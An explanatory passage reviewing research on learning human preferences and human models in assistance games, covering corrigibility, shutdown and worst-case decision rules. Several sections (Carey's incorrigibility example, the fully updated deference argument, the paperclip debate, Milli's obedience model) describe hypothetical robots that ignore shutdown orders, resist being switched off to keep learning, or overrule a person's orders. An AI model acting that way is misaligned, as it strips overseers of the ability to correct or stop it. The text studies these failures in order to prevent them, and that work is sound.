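A designer who doesn't trust any particular human model might let the robot learn the model along with the reward function. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to learn both. The paper calls the rule that turns a person's reward function into her behaviour a *planner*. A planner includes all her biases and mistakes, so it is a human model. The paper's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.

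Suppose Harriet always books the expensive hotel. She may like expensive hotels and choose what she likes, or she may like cheap ones and always choose what she likes least. The robot starts out considering the two tastes equally likely and is 99 percent sure, whatever her taste, that she chooses what she likes. After one booking, it is 99 percent sure that she likes expensive hotels. After a million bookings it is still 99 percent sure, because both explanations predict every booking. If it had started with even odds on the two ways of choosing, it would have stayed at 50 percent forever. The robot learns from the data only that she books expensive hotels, and the rest of its conclusion comes from its prior about how she chooses.

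Watching a person in more situations wouldn't show whether she is maximising her reward or minimising its reverse, because both produce the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if the robot knows nothing about her planner, the process that turns her reward into actions, then whatever the robot does, it may lose at least half of the most it could lose by acting on the wrong reward function.

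The usual remedy for this kind of problem is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They find three explanations that are about as short as any can be:

- She cares about nothing, and her planner always produces her actual behaviour.
- She gets a reward for doing exactly what she does, and takes whatever action brings the most immediate reward.
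- She gets a penalty for doing exactly what she does, and takes whatever action brings the least.

The explanation of a person's behavior that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify each of the person's biases and how strong it is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally, citing, among other things, how much cultures differ in what they count as rational. They also concede that the results depend on the programming language, since the reasonable explanation could have the shortest program in a contrived language.

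A robot that accepted the second explanation would copy Harriet, including her mistakes, while one that accepted the third would do anything except what she would do. A preference for simplicity counts somewhat against the third, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes extra code. If each additional bit halves an explanation's probability and the reversal takes ten bits, the second explanation is about a thousand times as probable as the third. But the reasonable explanation might need many thousands of extra bits, in which case it would receive almost no probability.

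Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the designer has to supply *normative assumptions*, which cannot be derived from observation and concern which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They note that people routinely agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, and infer that people must share such assumptions. Even a weak assumption can help a great deal. In the hotel example, assuming that people rarely aim for what they like least is enough.

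### An attempt to learn the biases

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much a few such assumptions would help. They simulated 12 people who moved around small grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some planned well. Others looked only a few steps ahead, misjudged how often their moves would go astray, or gave in to nearby temptations. Half of the 12 also chose noisily, as the Boltzmann-rational model describes. The researchers used a neural network to learn how each person planned and then infer the rewards, assuming that each person planned the same way on every grid.

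One method first trained the network on 7,000 grids with known rewards. The other, which was given no rewards, first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. The table shows how much reward, as a percentage of the maximum, a robot would collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards.

| How the robot models the person | People without noise | People with noise | All |
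|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann-rational planning | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learns from grids with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, starts from perfect planning and then learns | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network, learns with no such start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation, assumes perfect planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

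On average, learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network was a poor planner, and for people without noise, an exact calculation that ignored their biases did better than either learning method. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, robots would need a mixture of learning and knowledge about human biases.

The network's planning errors reflect the technology of 2019, and better networks should make fewer of them. The 3 percent has a different cause. Without known rewards or a starting assumption that people plan well, even a better network could fit the behaviour with the wrong combination of planner and rewards, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

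Both successful methods need information from outside the data. For the first, someone has to know what people want in some situations and hope that they have the same biases elsewhere, which Shah and colleagues call a very strong assumption. The second works only if people are reasonably good at getting what they want. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever remove all error from models of how preferences lead to behaviour, since building a complete one would mean answering many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

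### A shutdown order that teaches the robot nothing

People want an off switch partly in case the robot has learned the wrong thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines whether a robot that treats orders as evidence would still obey a shutdown order if its programmers had made a mistake. AI safety researchers call a machine that accepts this kind of correction *corrigible*.

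In Carey's model, the robot chooses between a safe option, worth 1 to the person, and a risky one, worth 2 if a parameter θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which it is. There is also a 10 percent chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, in which case the robot believes that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. The faulty robot has the right prior over θ, but it does not allow for the possibility that its table of rewards is wrong.

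The faulty robot always takes the risky option, since even 2 is better than 1. In 5 percent of all cases, the sign is wrong and θ is 1, so the person loses 50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average payoff is −1.05, so the person would be better off without the robot.

Carey then lets the person order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has started on the risky option but before any harm occurs. The faulty robot ignores the order, so the average doesn't improve. According to its table, continuing is best whether θ is 0 or 1, so nobody who knew θ would deliberately order a shutdown. The robot therefore treats the order as one of the rare random mistakes that its human model allows. Such a mistake is equally likely for both values of θ, so neither this order nor ten more would change the robot's beliefs.

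Like any robot whose prior rules out harm, the robot gains nothing by deferring. A small amount of doubt would fix this. Suppose the robot gave a 1 percent probability to the correct table of rewards and expected mistaken shutdown orders half a percent of the time. After a single order, it would put the probability of losing 50 at one half. Continuing would be worth about −11 on average, so it would shut down.

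Carey notes that a wrong prior or discount rate can cause the same failure, and that the earlier theorems don't apply because they assume the robot's posterior is correct. Programming the robot to obey every shutdown order would prevent the loss in this example, unless the robot could avoid the place where people can give the order.

Rewarding the robot for accepting a shutdown is unreliable too. If the reward is large, even a correctly programmed robot shuts itself down and is useless. If the reward exactly matches what the robot expects to gain by continuing, the robot accepts the shutdown when avoiding the button is even slightly worse for it than taking the normal route, and avoids the button when doing so is even slightly better.

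Checking whether the robot's model predicts a person's orders won't catch every mistake. Carey describes a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and has a single label for both. The person keeps choosing the good action, and the robot predicts the label correctly every time. When the robot starts acting alone, it performs the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot passes this check but never shuts down.

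### The problem of fully updated deference

Carey's robot contains a mistake that its programmers could in principle have found. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky, have a more general objection. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* gives the argument, which has six premises:

1. The robot is unsure which of several utility functions is the right one, and treats human behaviour as evidence about it.
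2. Once it knew the right one, it could satisfy it much better than people could by themselves.
3. It can find out by watching people, so it doesn't have to let them take over.
4. When there is no more evidence worth collecting, it averages over any uncertainty that remains. From then on, it acts as if it had a fixed utility function, T.
5. It can foresee all this, so it already has a reason to prevent people from shutting it down.
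6. For any prior that anybody now knows how to write down, T will be very far from what people want.

Suppose a robot knows that Harriet wants a holiday either by the sea or in the mountains, and that the two are equally likely. The right holiday is worth 100 to her if the robot plans it and 60 if she plans it herself, and the wrong one is worth nothing. If the robot can only guess or shut down, it should shut down, because a guess is worth 50 on average and her own plan is worth 60. This is the original case for deference. But if the robot can stay on, watch which brochures she reads and then plan the right holiday, staying on is worth nearly 100. The robot therefore prefers to stay on even if she tries to switch it off.

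The fifth premise relies on the fact that a Bayesian reasoner can't expect its beliefs to change in a particular direction. If people can foresee that the robot will eventually want to run things without them, a sufficiently capable robot can foresee it too and will act on that now.

Making the evidence less informative doesn't restore deference. Arbital describes a robot that believes it can't learn from human behaviour which utility function is right. This robot would have no reason to let people switch it off, because it would have no reason to think they would do better afterwards. If no evidence at all could show which utility function was right, the robot would maximise the average of those it considers possible.

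The off-switch game avoids the problem because it ends after one decision. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends it to 100 rounds, with two actions the robot could propose. If the robot proposes the first and Harriet orders it to shut down, it correctly concludes that the first action is harmful. But it still has 99 rounds to propose the second, so it stays on and waits. Giving her a third answer, "wait", restores deference. A rational person would say "wait" if another action might be worth taking, so an order to shut down now means that none is. This repair works only because the robot is right about when she would say "wait" and when she would order a shutdown.

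### Whether anyone may assume a correct learning procedure

Without the sixth premise, the argument is much less alarming. Suppose the right utility function is among those the robot considers possible, and the robot learns about it correctly. If the robot refuses to shut down because it expects to do better for Harriet by staying on, and it is right, she gets a holiday worth nearly 100 instead of 60. If it is wrong, its beliefs are at fault, and a more capable robot should make fewer such errors, unless its developers selected it for getting results rather than for accurate beliefs.

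But this reply assumes that the robot's procedure would learn human preferences correctly from unlimited data. Most people want an off switch because they don't trust anybody to write such a procedure. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that inferring preferences from behaviour needs assumptions that the data can't supply. If the designer gets these assumptions wrong, the robot's uncertainty about preferences delays the mistake but doesn't prevent it.

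Russell and Yudkowsky debated the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The post imagines a robot that has learned only that people want paperclips in their favourite colour. It resists shutdown, finds out that the colour is red, and covers the universe in red paperclips. Russell objected that a robot could become certain of something so wrong only if its prior gave every other possibility zero probability. He also argued that the robot can propose staying on to observe people, and that unless it is certain this is harmless, it has a reason to let them refuse.

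Yudkowsky answered that the robot doesn't have to be certain to stop learning. It stops when it expects no further evidence worth gathering, and then acts on the average of the possibilities that remain. He expects that average to be disastrous for any learning rule anybody can currently state. He accepted that a perfect rule might exist, and that it is probably much simpler than a full description of human preferences. He added that a machine with such a rule would be safe to leave alone, but people still couldn't shut it down or correct a mistake in the rule.

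According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell's argument works unless the robot could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct, in which case Yudkowsky's does. In other words, they disagree about whether a designer may assume that the robot's learning procedure is correct. A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that human irrationality does little harm in itself if the robot knows exactly what form it takes. Another comment gives the example of a robot that is convinced Harriet loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, the robot concludes that she has a bias against admitting that she loves vanilla.

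Uncertainty might still be useful as a stopgap if it will be a long time before robots have learned nearly all they can. In that time, cognitive scientists could improve the human model, and developers could inspect what a robot had learned before giving it more power. But a robot can stop deferring to a person who makes mistakes long before it has learned all it can. For example, the robot whose belief about U had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20 deferred to a Boltzmann-rational Harriet with β at 10. Suppose each further observation measures U with a standard error of 20, and the robot's estimate stays at 10. After one observation the robot is indifferent between asking and acting, and after two it acts without asking. The result is the same whether the observations are accurate or the robot is misreading them.

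Russell also argued that the learned utility function doesn't have to be perfect. If maximising it gave people 99.9 percent of what the right one would, they would probably still be far better off than without the robot. This is true, but the 0.1 percent measures error in utility, whereas the robot uses evidence to find the preferences that best predict behaviour. Skalse and Abate's result on discount rates showed that those preferences can be badly wrong even if the human model is almost right. They fit the behaviour perfectly, so more of the same data would never give the robot a reason to reject them.

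## What people lose when the assistant's model of them is wrong

A robot's model of Harriet determines whether it asks her, but what she gets depends on how she really behaves. In Russell's hotel example, suppose the robot's prior is correct, so the rooms it finds really are worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. If she answers wrongly with probability e, deferring gives her an average of

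(1 − e) · 18 − e · 8 = 18 − 26e.

Booking without asking gives her 10. Asking is better for her as long as her error rate e is below about 31 percent, which is also where the robot would stop deferring if it knew e. A wrong estimate of e therefore does her no harm unless the estimate and the true rate fall on opposite sides of that threshold. If the robot assumes 5 percent and the true rate is 25 percent, it still asks, which is the best option available, and she gets 11.5.

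| | She never errs | She errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes no errors, so it asks | 18 | 7.6 |
| Robot assumes 40% errors, so it books without asking | 10 | 10 |

In this example, trusting her too much loses 2.4 and trusting her too little loses 8. These losses depend on the prior. If her answers are at least as good as coin flips, misplaced trust loses at most half the difference between A and B, and misplaced distrust loses at most the smaller of A and B. These limits are 5 and 8 for Russell's robot, but 20 and 0.5 for Neth's more confident one. If Neth's robot has the right prior, asking an unreliable person could lose far more than failing to ask a reliable one.

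The two mistakes also differ in who ends up in control. A robot that trusts Harriet too much still leaves the decision to her. She may notice that she keeps approving bad rooms and be more careful, or the designer may compare her answers with how her stays turned out and correct the assumed error rate. If the robot trusts her too little, she loses the decision as well as the 8, and the robot never collects the answers that would reveal its mistake.

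Letting Harriet keep control also limits the damage from a wrong prior. Suppose the robot believes that rooms are worth −10 to 90, as Neth's robot does, when they are really worth −60 to 40. If it books without asking, Harriet loses 10 on average. If it asks and she errs 5 percent of the time, she gains 6.7 on average. Even if she errs 40 percent of the time, she loses only 2.4.

### Obedience and value

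Milli and colleagues model a robot that can follow or ignore each of Harriet's orders, and it faces the same conflict. They define its *autonomy advantage* as how much more reward, on average, its action earns than the action she ordered. The advantage is zero whenever the robot obeys, and it can be negative if the robot has a wrong prior or a wrong model of the human. This risk depends partly on how the robot estimates her preferences.

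The best robot uses the posterior average, and the robot without a prior goes by her orders alone. They also consider a third robot, which needs less computation than the best one and acts on the single most probable set of preferences, given the prior and her orders. The three robots can differ on her first order. None of them will follow an order that would be the best choice under none of the preferences in its model. The robot without a prior follows every other first order, provided the designer sets a loose enough cap on how strong her preferences can be. (Without a cap, there is no best fit to a single order, because stronger preferences always fit it better.) The other two may refuse, since a strong prior can outweigh one order. The third robot may refuse even when the best robot would obey. For example, the most probable set of preferences may favor the cheap hotel, while several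 less probable sets all favor the expensive one.

A wrong β is harmless to the robot without a prior, but it can change what the other two robots do. Suppose a robot is 80 percent sure that Harriet prefers a cheap hotel by 10, and otherwise she prefers a nicer one by 10. She orders the nicer one. If the robot assumes that β is 5, her order multiplies the odds that she prefers the nicer hotel by about 7.4, and the robot obeys. If it assumes that β is 10, her order multiplies those odds by only about 2.7, and the robot books the cheap one. When the prior is right and β is really 5, the robot that assumes 5 books the hotel she prefers 88 percent of the time, and the robot that assumes 10 does so 80 percent of the time. If β is really 10, the robot that assumes 5 books the hotel she prefers only 73 percent of the time, less than the 80 percent it would achieve by ignoring her order and always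 booking the cheap one.

The more serious errors concern what she cares about. Milli and colleagues describe each option by a list of features, such as price and noise, and her preferences by a weight on each feature. In their simulations, she cares about ten features. When the robot's list also includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more than it would with the right list, but it still does better than a robot that always obeys, and it eventually learns to ignore the extras. When the list leaves out some of the features she cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys.

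A robot that considers only price can explain an order for the cheapest hotel or the most expensive one, but not for anything in between. If Harriet orders a mid-priced hotel because it is quiet, the robot treats the order as a mistake and overrules her. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features in the robot's model rather than too few.

The paper also proposes a test for missing features. The robot obeys Harriet's first ten orders whatever it thinks of them. For each one, it works out which preferences would best fit that order alone, and checks whether it would have followed the order given those preferences. If its list of features is complete, the answer should nearly always be yes. If it would have refused too many of the orders, it concludes that its list is wrong and goes on obeying. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimate. In the simulations,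 a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The test works only for the robot without a prior, because the others may refuse a first order for other reasons.

However, the test can fail to detect a missing feature. Harriet chooses among ten options in these simulations, and ten random points in nine-dimensional space are all corners of the shape they span. Each option is therefore best for some combination of nine weights, so a robot that lacks one of the ten features can explain any single order and should pass. The missing feature does little harm here because all ten matter about equally, and a robot with the other nine weights exactly right would still get about 95 percent of the best achievable value. But the robot would pass just as easily if it lacked the feature Harriet cared about most, such as whether the building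 is safe.

### Biases that help and biases that mislead

Harriet's mistakes in these simulations are random, but real people also make systematic ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. In one experiment, a robot watched each person act in 20 small random environments and tried to identify that person's reward function from 64 candidates. When the robot knew exactly how the person was irrational, it could identify the reward better than for a perfectly rational person under seven of the eight kinds, at some strength of the irrationality. The exception was the kind that included loss aversion.

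This surprising result has the same explanation as Gölz and colleagues' result. Noisy choices reveal how much a person cares, while a rational person makes the same choice under many different preferences. If Harriet is Boltzmann-rational, she takes the window seat 73 percent of the time when her preference for it is β and 95 percent when it is 3β. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about her reward, while a Boltzmann-rational person's complete pattern of choices identifies it exactly.

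They found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their reward, so a robot that watched them typically gave the true reward a probability of 25 percent, no better than a guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead also merged, except those who cared a lot about speed, who drove off the road to overtake. After watching these drivers, the robot typically gave the true reward a probability of 50 percent.

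The robot's performance differed less. In a familiar task, many wrong rewards lead to nearly the right behaviour. Chan and colleagues used another inference method, had the robot plan with the reward it inferred, and scored the result on a normalised scale. The robot scored 0.94 after watching drivers who planned three steps ahead and 0.98 after watching those who planned five. With drivers who planned seven steps ahead, it still scored 0.86, even though the inferred reward bore little resemblance to the true one.

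These gains require the right human model. When the robot instead treated every person as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences became much worse, and in some cases it would have done better to keep its prior. In one grid, for example, a person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A robot that assumes she considered both concludes that the larger one can't be worth much more to her. The choice of model affected the results far more than the kind of irrationality did.

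An approximate model was often good enough. A robot usually did much better than one that assumed random noise if it knew the kind of bias but not its strength, or knew that the person was short-sighted but had the wrong formula for it. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a slightly wrong discount rate can lead to a completely wrong reward, because their examples need huge rewards and penalties that almost cancel out, while the robots in these experiments chose from short lists of modest rewards.

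### People who try to teach

A robot can also be wrong about whether Harriet is trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a *literal* robot, which assumes that she is simply pursuing her goal, with a *pedagogic* one, which assumes that she chooses her actions to be informative.

In their example, a robot watches Harriet to learn whether it may walk on the grass. When grass is allowed, she always takes it if she is teaching, and otherwise she is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement. Suppose grass is initially as likely to be allowed as not, and the robot sees her take the pavement. The literal robot, which assumes she isn't teaching, puts the probability that grass is allowed at one third. The pedagogic robot, which assumes she is, is certain that it isn't allowed. If crossing the grass gains 3 when it is allowed and loses 1 when it isn't,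 the average results are as follows.

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| She is teaching | 1 | 1.5 |
| She isn't teaching | 1 | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan prove that in any game where human and robot share a payoff, a literal robot with a teaching human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. With a literal robot, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't, since otherwise she would have no reason to teach. The literal robot is also by definition the best one for a person who doesn't teach, so a pedagogic robot can't do better with her.

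The theorem compares the two mismatched pairs but doesn't determine which robot to build. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot does better on average if more than a third of people teach. The literal robot has the better worst case, 1 rather than 0.75, and the same proof shows that its worst case is at least as good in every such game.

Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid with safe and dangerous tiles. Some earned points only for their own moves. The others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't statistically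 significant.

This happened even though the pedagogic model came from cognitive science, had parameters fitted to these participants, and predicted their actions fairly well. Milli and Dragan found evidence that people differ in how much they teach, which hurts the pedagogic robot more. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference. They also found that a model can predict people's actions better but lead to worse inferences about what they want, so a designer can't choose a human model by its predictive accuracy alone.

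In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) defend the pedagogic robot by arguing that it gives people more control. In their example, Harriet and a robot have stacked two blocks and each has one more to place. She wants either both remaining blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot starts out 20 percent sure that she wants both at the side.

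If she wants the first shape, she can't get it from a literal robot. Putting her block at the side is also a reasonable move for someone who wants the second shape, so the robot's probability for the first rises only to one third, and it puts its own block on top. If she puts her block on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the second shape and completes it. She can't get the first shape whenever the robot's initial probability for it is below one third.

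A pedagogic robot reasons that if Harriet had wanted the second shape, she would have put her block on top, because that would have left no doubt. It therefore takes a block at the side as a request for the first shape, so Harriet can get either shape whatever the robot believed beforehand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot corrigible, in the narrow sense that she can steer it to any of her goals. They prove that one round of such reasoning is enough to play the whole game optimally if each goal has its own signal and sending the signal carries no penalty.

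The proof assumes that Harriet anticipates how a literal robot would respond to each move and, in the limit, that she never makes a mistake. If she doesn't teach and wants the second shape, she puts her block at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot then builds the wrong shape. With 1 point for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one, the pedagogic robot scores an average of 2 if she teaches and 1.2 if she doesn't, while the literal robot scores 1.6 either way. So if fewer than half of people teach, people do better on average with the literal robot. But anyone who learns the code can get either shape from the pedagogic robot, while no one can get the first shape from the literal one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in simulation, so it is unclear whether people would learn the code.

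### An assistant that learns without a human model

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the assistant needs no model of Harriet. In each round, she sees what she currently wants and acts. The assistant sees only her action and responds, and then both see the reward. Over many rounds, the assistant learns which response to each of her actions earns the most reward.

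Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the pair will earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4) over T rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore goes to zero. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets Harriet announce a change of plan, the shortfall grows only as fast as √T. They also show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

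The guarantee depends instead on strong assumptions about Harriet. She has to follow a prescribed algorithm, which uses all her past preferences to compute a joint plan for both players. She then plays her part of the plan and changes plans rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Her preferences may change over time, but not in response to earlier rounds. If she doesn't follow the algorithm, a weaker guarantee still holds. The assistant does nearly as well as the best fixed rule for responding to her actions, as long as her actions don't depend on what it did before.

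The assistant also has to see the true reward after every round, whereas the other robots had to infer it from her behaviour. In practice it would probably have to rely on her ratings, which can be wrong if she sees only part of what happened. The bounds are very loose. With ten actions for each player and a hidden constant of 1, the first bound guarantees nothing until after more than a hundred trillion rounds, and the second guarantees nothing for the first few billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

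### Assistants trained on eight models of people

The most detailed evidence on how a wrong human model affects an assistant's usefulness comes from the building game *Minecraft*. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. The assistant learns to predict both the plan and the person's next action, then searches ahead for the most useful thing to do.

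Training requires a simulated person, and Laidlaw and colleagues built eight. Two were trained with reinforcement learning to build well. One of these, trained with the PPO algorithm, was approximately Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated recordings of five real people. The last three combined imitation with planning.

The two models trained with reinforcement learning built much faster than real people and predicted their actions very badly. The PPO model typically gave a person's actual next action a probability of about 1 in 200,000, which is worse than guessing uniformly among the game's 20,000 or so possible actions. The best imitation model gave the actual action a probability of about 15 percent, but built too slowly. Imitation with planning gave it about 14 percent and built at roughly human speed.

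Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models as users. The table shows the average number of blocks the user had to place or break for some of the assistant-user pairs reported in *AssistanceZero*. The two imitation-based models in the table used all the recordings.

| Human model used to train the assistant | User: imitation | User: imitation with planning | Median over all eight users |
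|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 250 | 241 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 191 | 230 | 227 |
| Reinforcement learning (AlphaZero) | 192 | 215 | 212 |
| Imitation | 166 | 204 | 201 |
| Imitation with planning | 159 | 183 | 182 |

With the user who imitated and planned, the matching assistant saved 67 actions and the PPO-trained one saved 20, while the finished share of the house stayed between 90 and 94 percent. This user therefore lost about 70 percent of the benefit when the assistant assumed a nearly rational person, but she was no worse off than building alone. The pure imitation user needed slightly fewer actions with the assistant trained on imitation with planning than with the matching one, but also finished slightly less of the house. The model that predicted people best was not the most useful one, as was also true in Milli and Dragan's experiment.

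An assistant can also leave the user worse off than working alone. The PPO user needed 389 actions alone and between 401 and 537 with an assistant, even one trained with that same user model. Losses in this game are small because anyone can remove a wrong block in one action. A mismatched assistant that could spend money or delete files might do much more harm.

Of the assistants trained with different human models, real people tried only the one trained on imitation with planning, so the comparison between human models relies on simulated users. Sixteen participants each built a house alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained mainly by imitation, and with an expert human helper. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the first assistant's helpfulness at 3.1, the second's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the first assistant than alone.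 Its response to correction impressed them most. After a participant broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it would break others like them.

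## Machines that plan for a whole class of human models

Like the other robots discussed so far, each *Minecraft* assistant planned for a single model of its user. A designer might examine a whole class of priors or human models, but the robot used only one prior and one human model. The designer could instead give the robot the whole class and have it choose the option that does best in the worst case.

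### Credal sets and the maximin rule

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that includes its own boundary and every weighted average of its members. It represents a belief too vague for a single distribution. An action's *lower expectation* is its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. The *maximin rule* chooses the action with the highest lower expectation. Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that including the averages never changes an action's lower expectation.

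The maximin rule is the same as maximising expected utility when the set contains only one distribution, and depends only on the worst possible outcome when the set contains every distribution. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of decision rules between these extremes.

Kosoy motivates credal sets with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on red the same as one on black from the same urn, but they value both bets on the unknown urn less. No single prior explains this, because the probabilities of red and black add up to one, so the two bets on either urn should be worth $100 in total. Someone whose credal set puts the chance of red between 40 and 60 percent would value each bet on the unknown urn at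 $40.

When a robot is unsure how reliable the human is, the maximin rule makes it less willing to defer than averaging over human models would, which can change its decision. In Russell's hotel example, deferring is worth 18 − 26e if Harriet's error rate is e, and booking at once is worth 10. Suppose the robot considers error rates of 5 and 40 percent. If it thinks them equally likely and averages, deferring is worth 12.15, so it asks Harriet. Under the maximin rule, it assumes the 40 percent rate, at which deferring is worth 7.6, so it books without asking. It would do so even if nearly all the evidence pointed to 5 percent, as long as its set of possible error rates still included 40 percent.

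### The hotel example in the worst case

Planning for the worst about the hotel has the opposite effect. Suppose the robot assumes that Harriet errs 5 percent of the time, but allows for 10 percent arbitrary contamination of its belief about U. Every booking is worth between −1,000 and 1,000. For each option, the worst case is that the contaminated 10 percent falls entirely on a booking worth −1,000. Booking at once is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91. Asking is worth 0.9 × 16.7 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000, or about 10, because Harriet stops 95 percent of the disastrous bookings.

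| Option | Base belief | Worst case, utilities within 1,000 | Worst case, utilities within 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 | −91 | −991 |
| Ask and obey | 16.7 | 10 | −35 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot defers when the bound is 1,000 but switches itself off when the bound is 10,000, because Harriet would approve one disaster in twenty. Its choice changes at a bound of about 3,000.

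An ordinary Bayesian robot could stop deferring if contamination of its prior added a small chance of an enormous benefit. This can't happen to a maximin robot, since an enormous benefit is never the worst case. Maximin also helps with Neth's confident robot, whose belief runs from −10 to 90. That robot books without asking if Harriet errs 2 percent of the time. If it plans for 1 percent contamination with a bound of 1,000, booking at once is worth 29.6 and asking is worth 39.1, so it asks. Contamination of 0.033 percent would be enough.

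The maximin robot therefore leaves people in control, but it may do nothing useful. It favours switching off because the model assigns that option a known utility of 0. Stopping could be the worst option for a car on a motorway or a machine that keeps a patient alive, and a realistic credal set would have to include that possibility.

If the robot allows for errors in both the prior and the human model, it becomes inactive sooner. When the human model is also 10 percent contaminated, Harriet's error rate could be as high as 14.5 percent. Even with utilities bounded by 1,000, asking is then worth −1.7 in the worst case, and the robot switches itself off. If the robot instead assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with β at 10, her mistakes about any one booking lose at most 2.8 on average. Asking is worth at least 14.5 at 10 percent contamination of the prior, however large the disasters could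 be. As with an ordinary robot, the result depends heavily on whether people still make mistakes when the stakes are enormous.

A designer who wants to avoid inaction could use a different worst-case rule that minimises the largest possible *regret*, which is how far an option falls short of the best option under the same distribution. With a bound of 10,000, the largest regret is about 44 for asking, 991 for booking and 1,009 for switching off, so the robot asks. This rule counts missed benefits as well as disasters, and Harriet's answers limit both.

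### Letting evidence determine the size of the set

The designer still has to decide how large the credal set should be. Löhr and colleagues let the data decide. Their system finds earlier cases that resemble the new one and includes every distribution that explains them nearly as well as the best-fitting distribution does. A distribution belongs to the set if its KL divergence from the observed frequencies is at most

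log(1/c) / n,

where n is the number of similar cases, weighted by how similar they are, and c is a cutoff for how well a distribution must fit. The system then takes the lowest and highest probability of each outcome within this limit. In tests on classification and reinforcement learning, their method avoided catastrophic decisions while giving up little average performance.

The same formula could give a range for Harriet's error rate. With c at 0.15, which corresponds to a confidence level of about 95 percent, the range is 0.3 to 20 percent if she gets one answer in 20 wrong, and 2.5 to 8.6 percent if she gets ten in 200 wrong. In the hotel example, with 10 percent contamination of the prior and utilities within 1,000, the robot defers as long as the highest error rate in its range is below about 13 percent. It would therefore switch itself off if it had seen the 20 answers, but defer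 if it had seen the 200.

This approach makes the robot most cautious about unfamiliar plans, for which n is close to zero. However, someone has to know which of Harriet's earlier answers were wrong. The robot also needs a good measure of similarity, because a record of ordinary bookings is weak evidence of how she would judge a rare disaster that resembles them.

### When an answer makes the robot less certain

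Under a single prior, the probability of an event after new evidence equals, on average, its probability before. But the range of probabilities in a credal set can widen whatever the evidence turns out to be, which statisticians call *dilation*. In an example from *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014), an agent knows the exact probability of an event but not how it relates to a second one. After learning whether the second event happened, the agent can't rule out any probability from 0 to 1 for the first. If the original probability was close to 0 or 1, the agent would have done much better to ignore what it learned.

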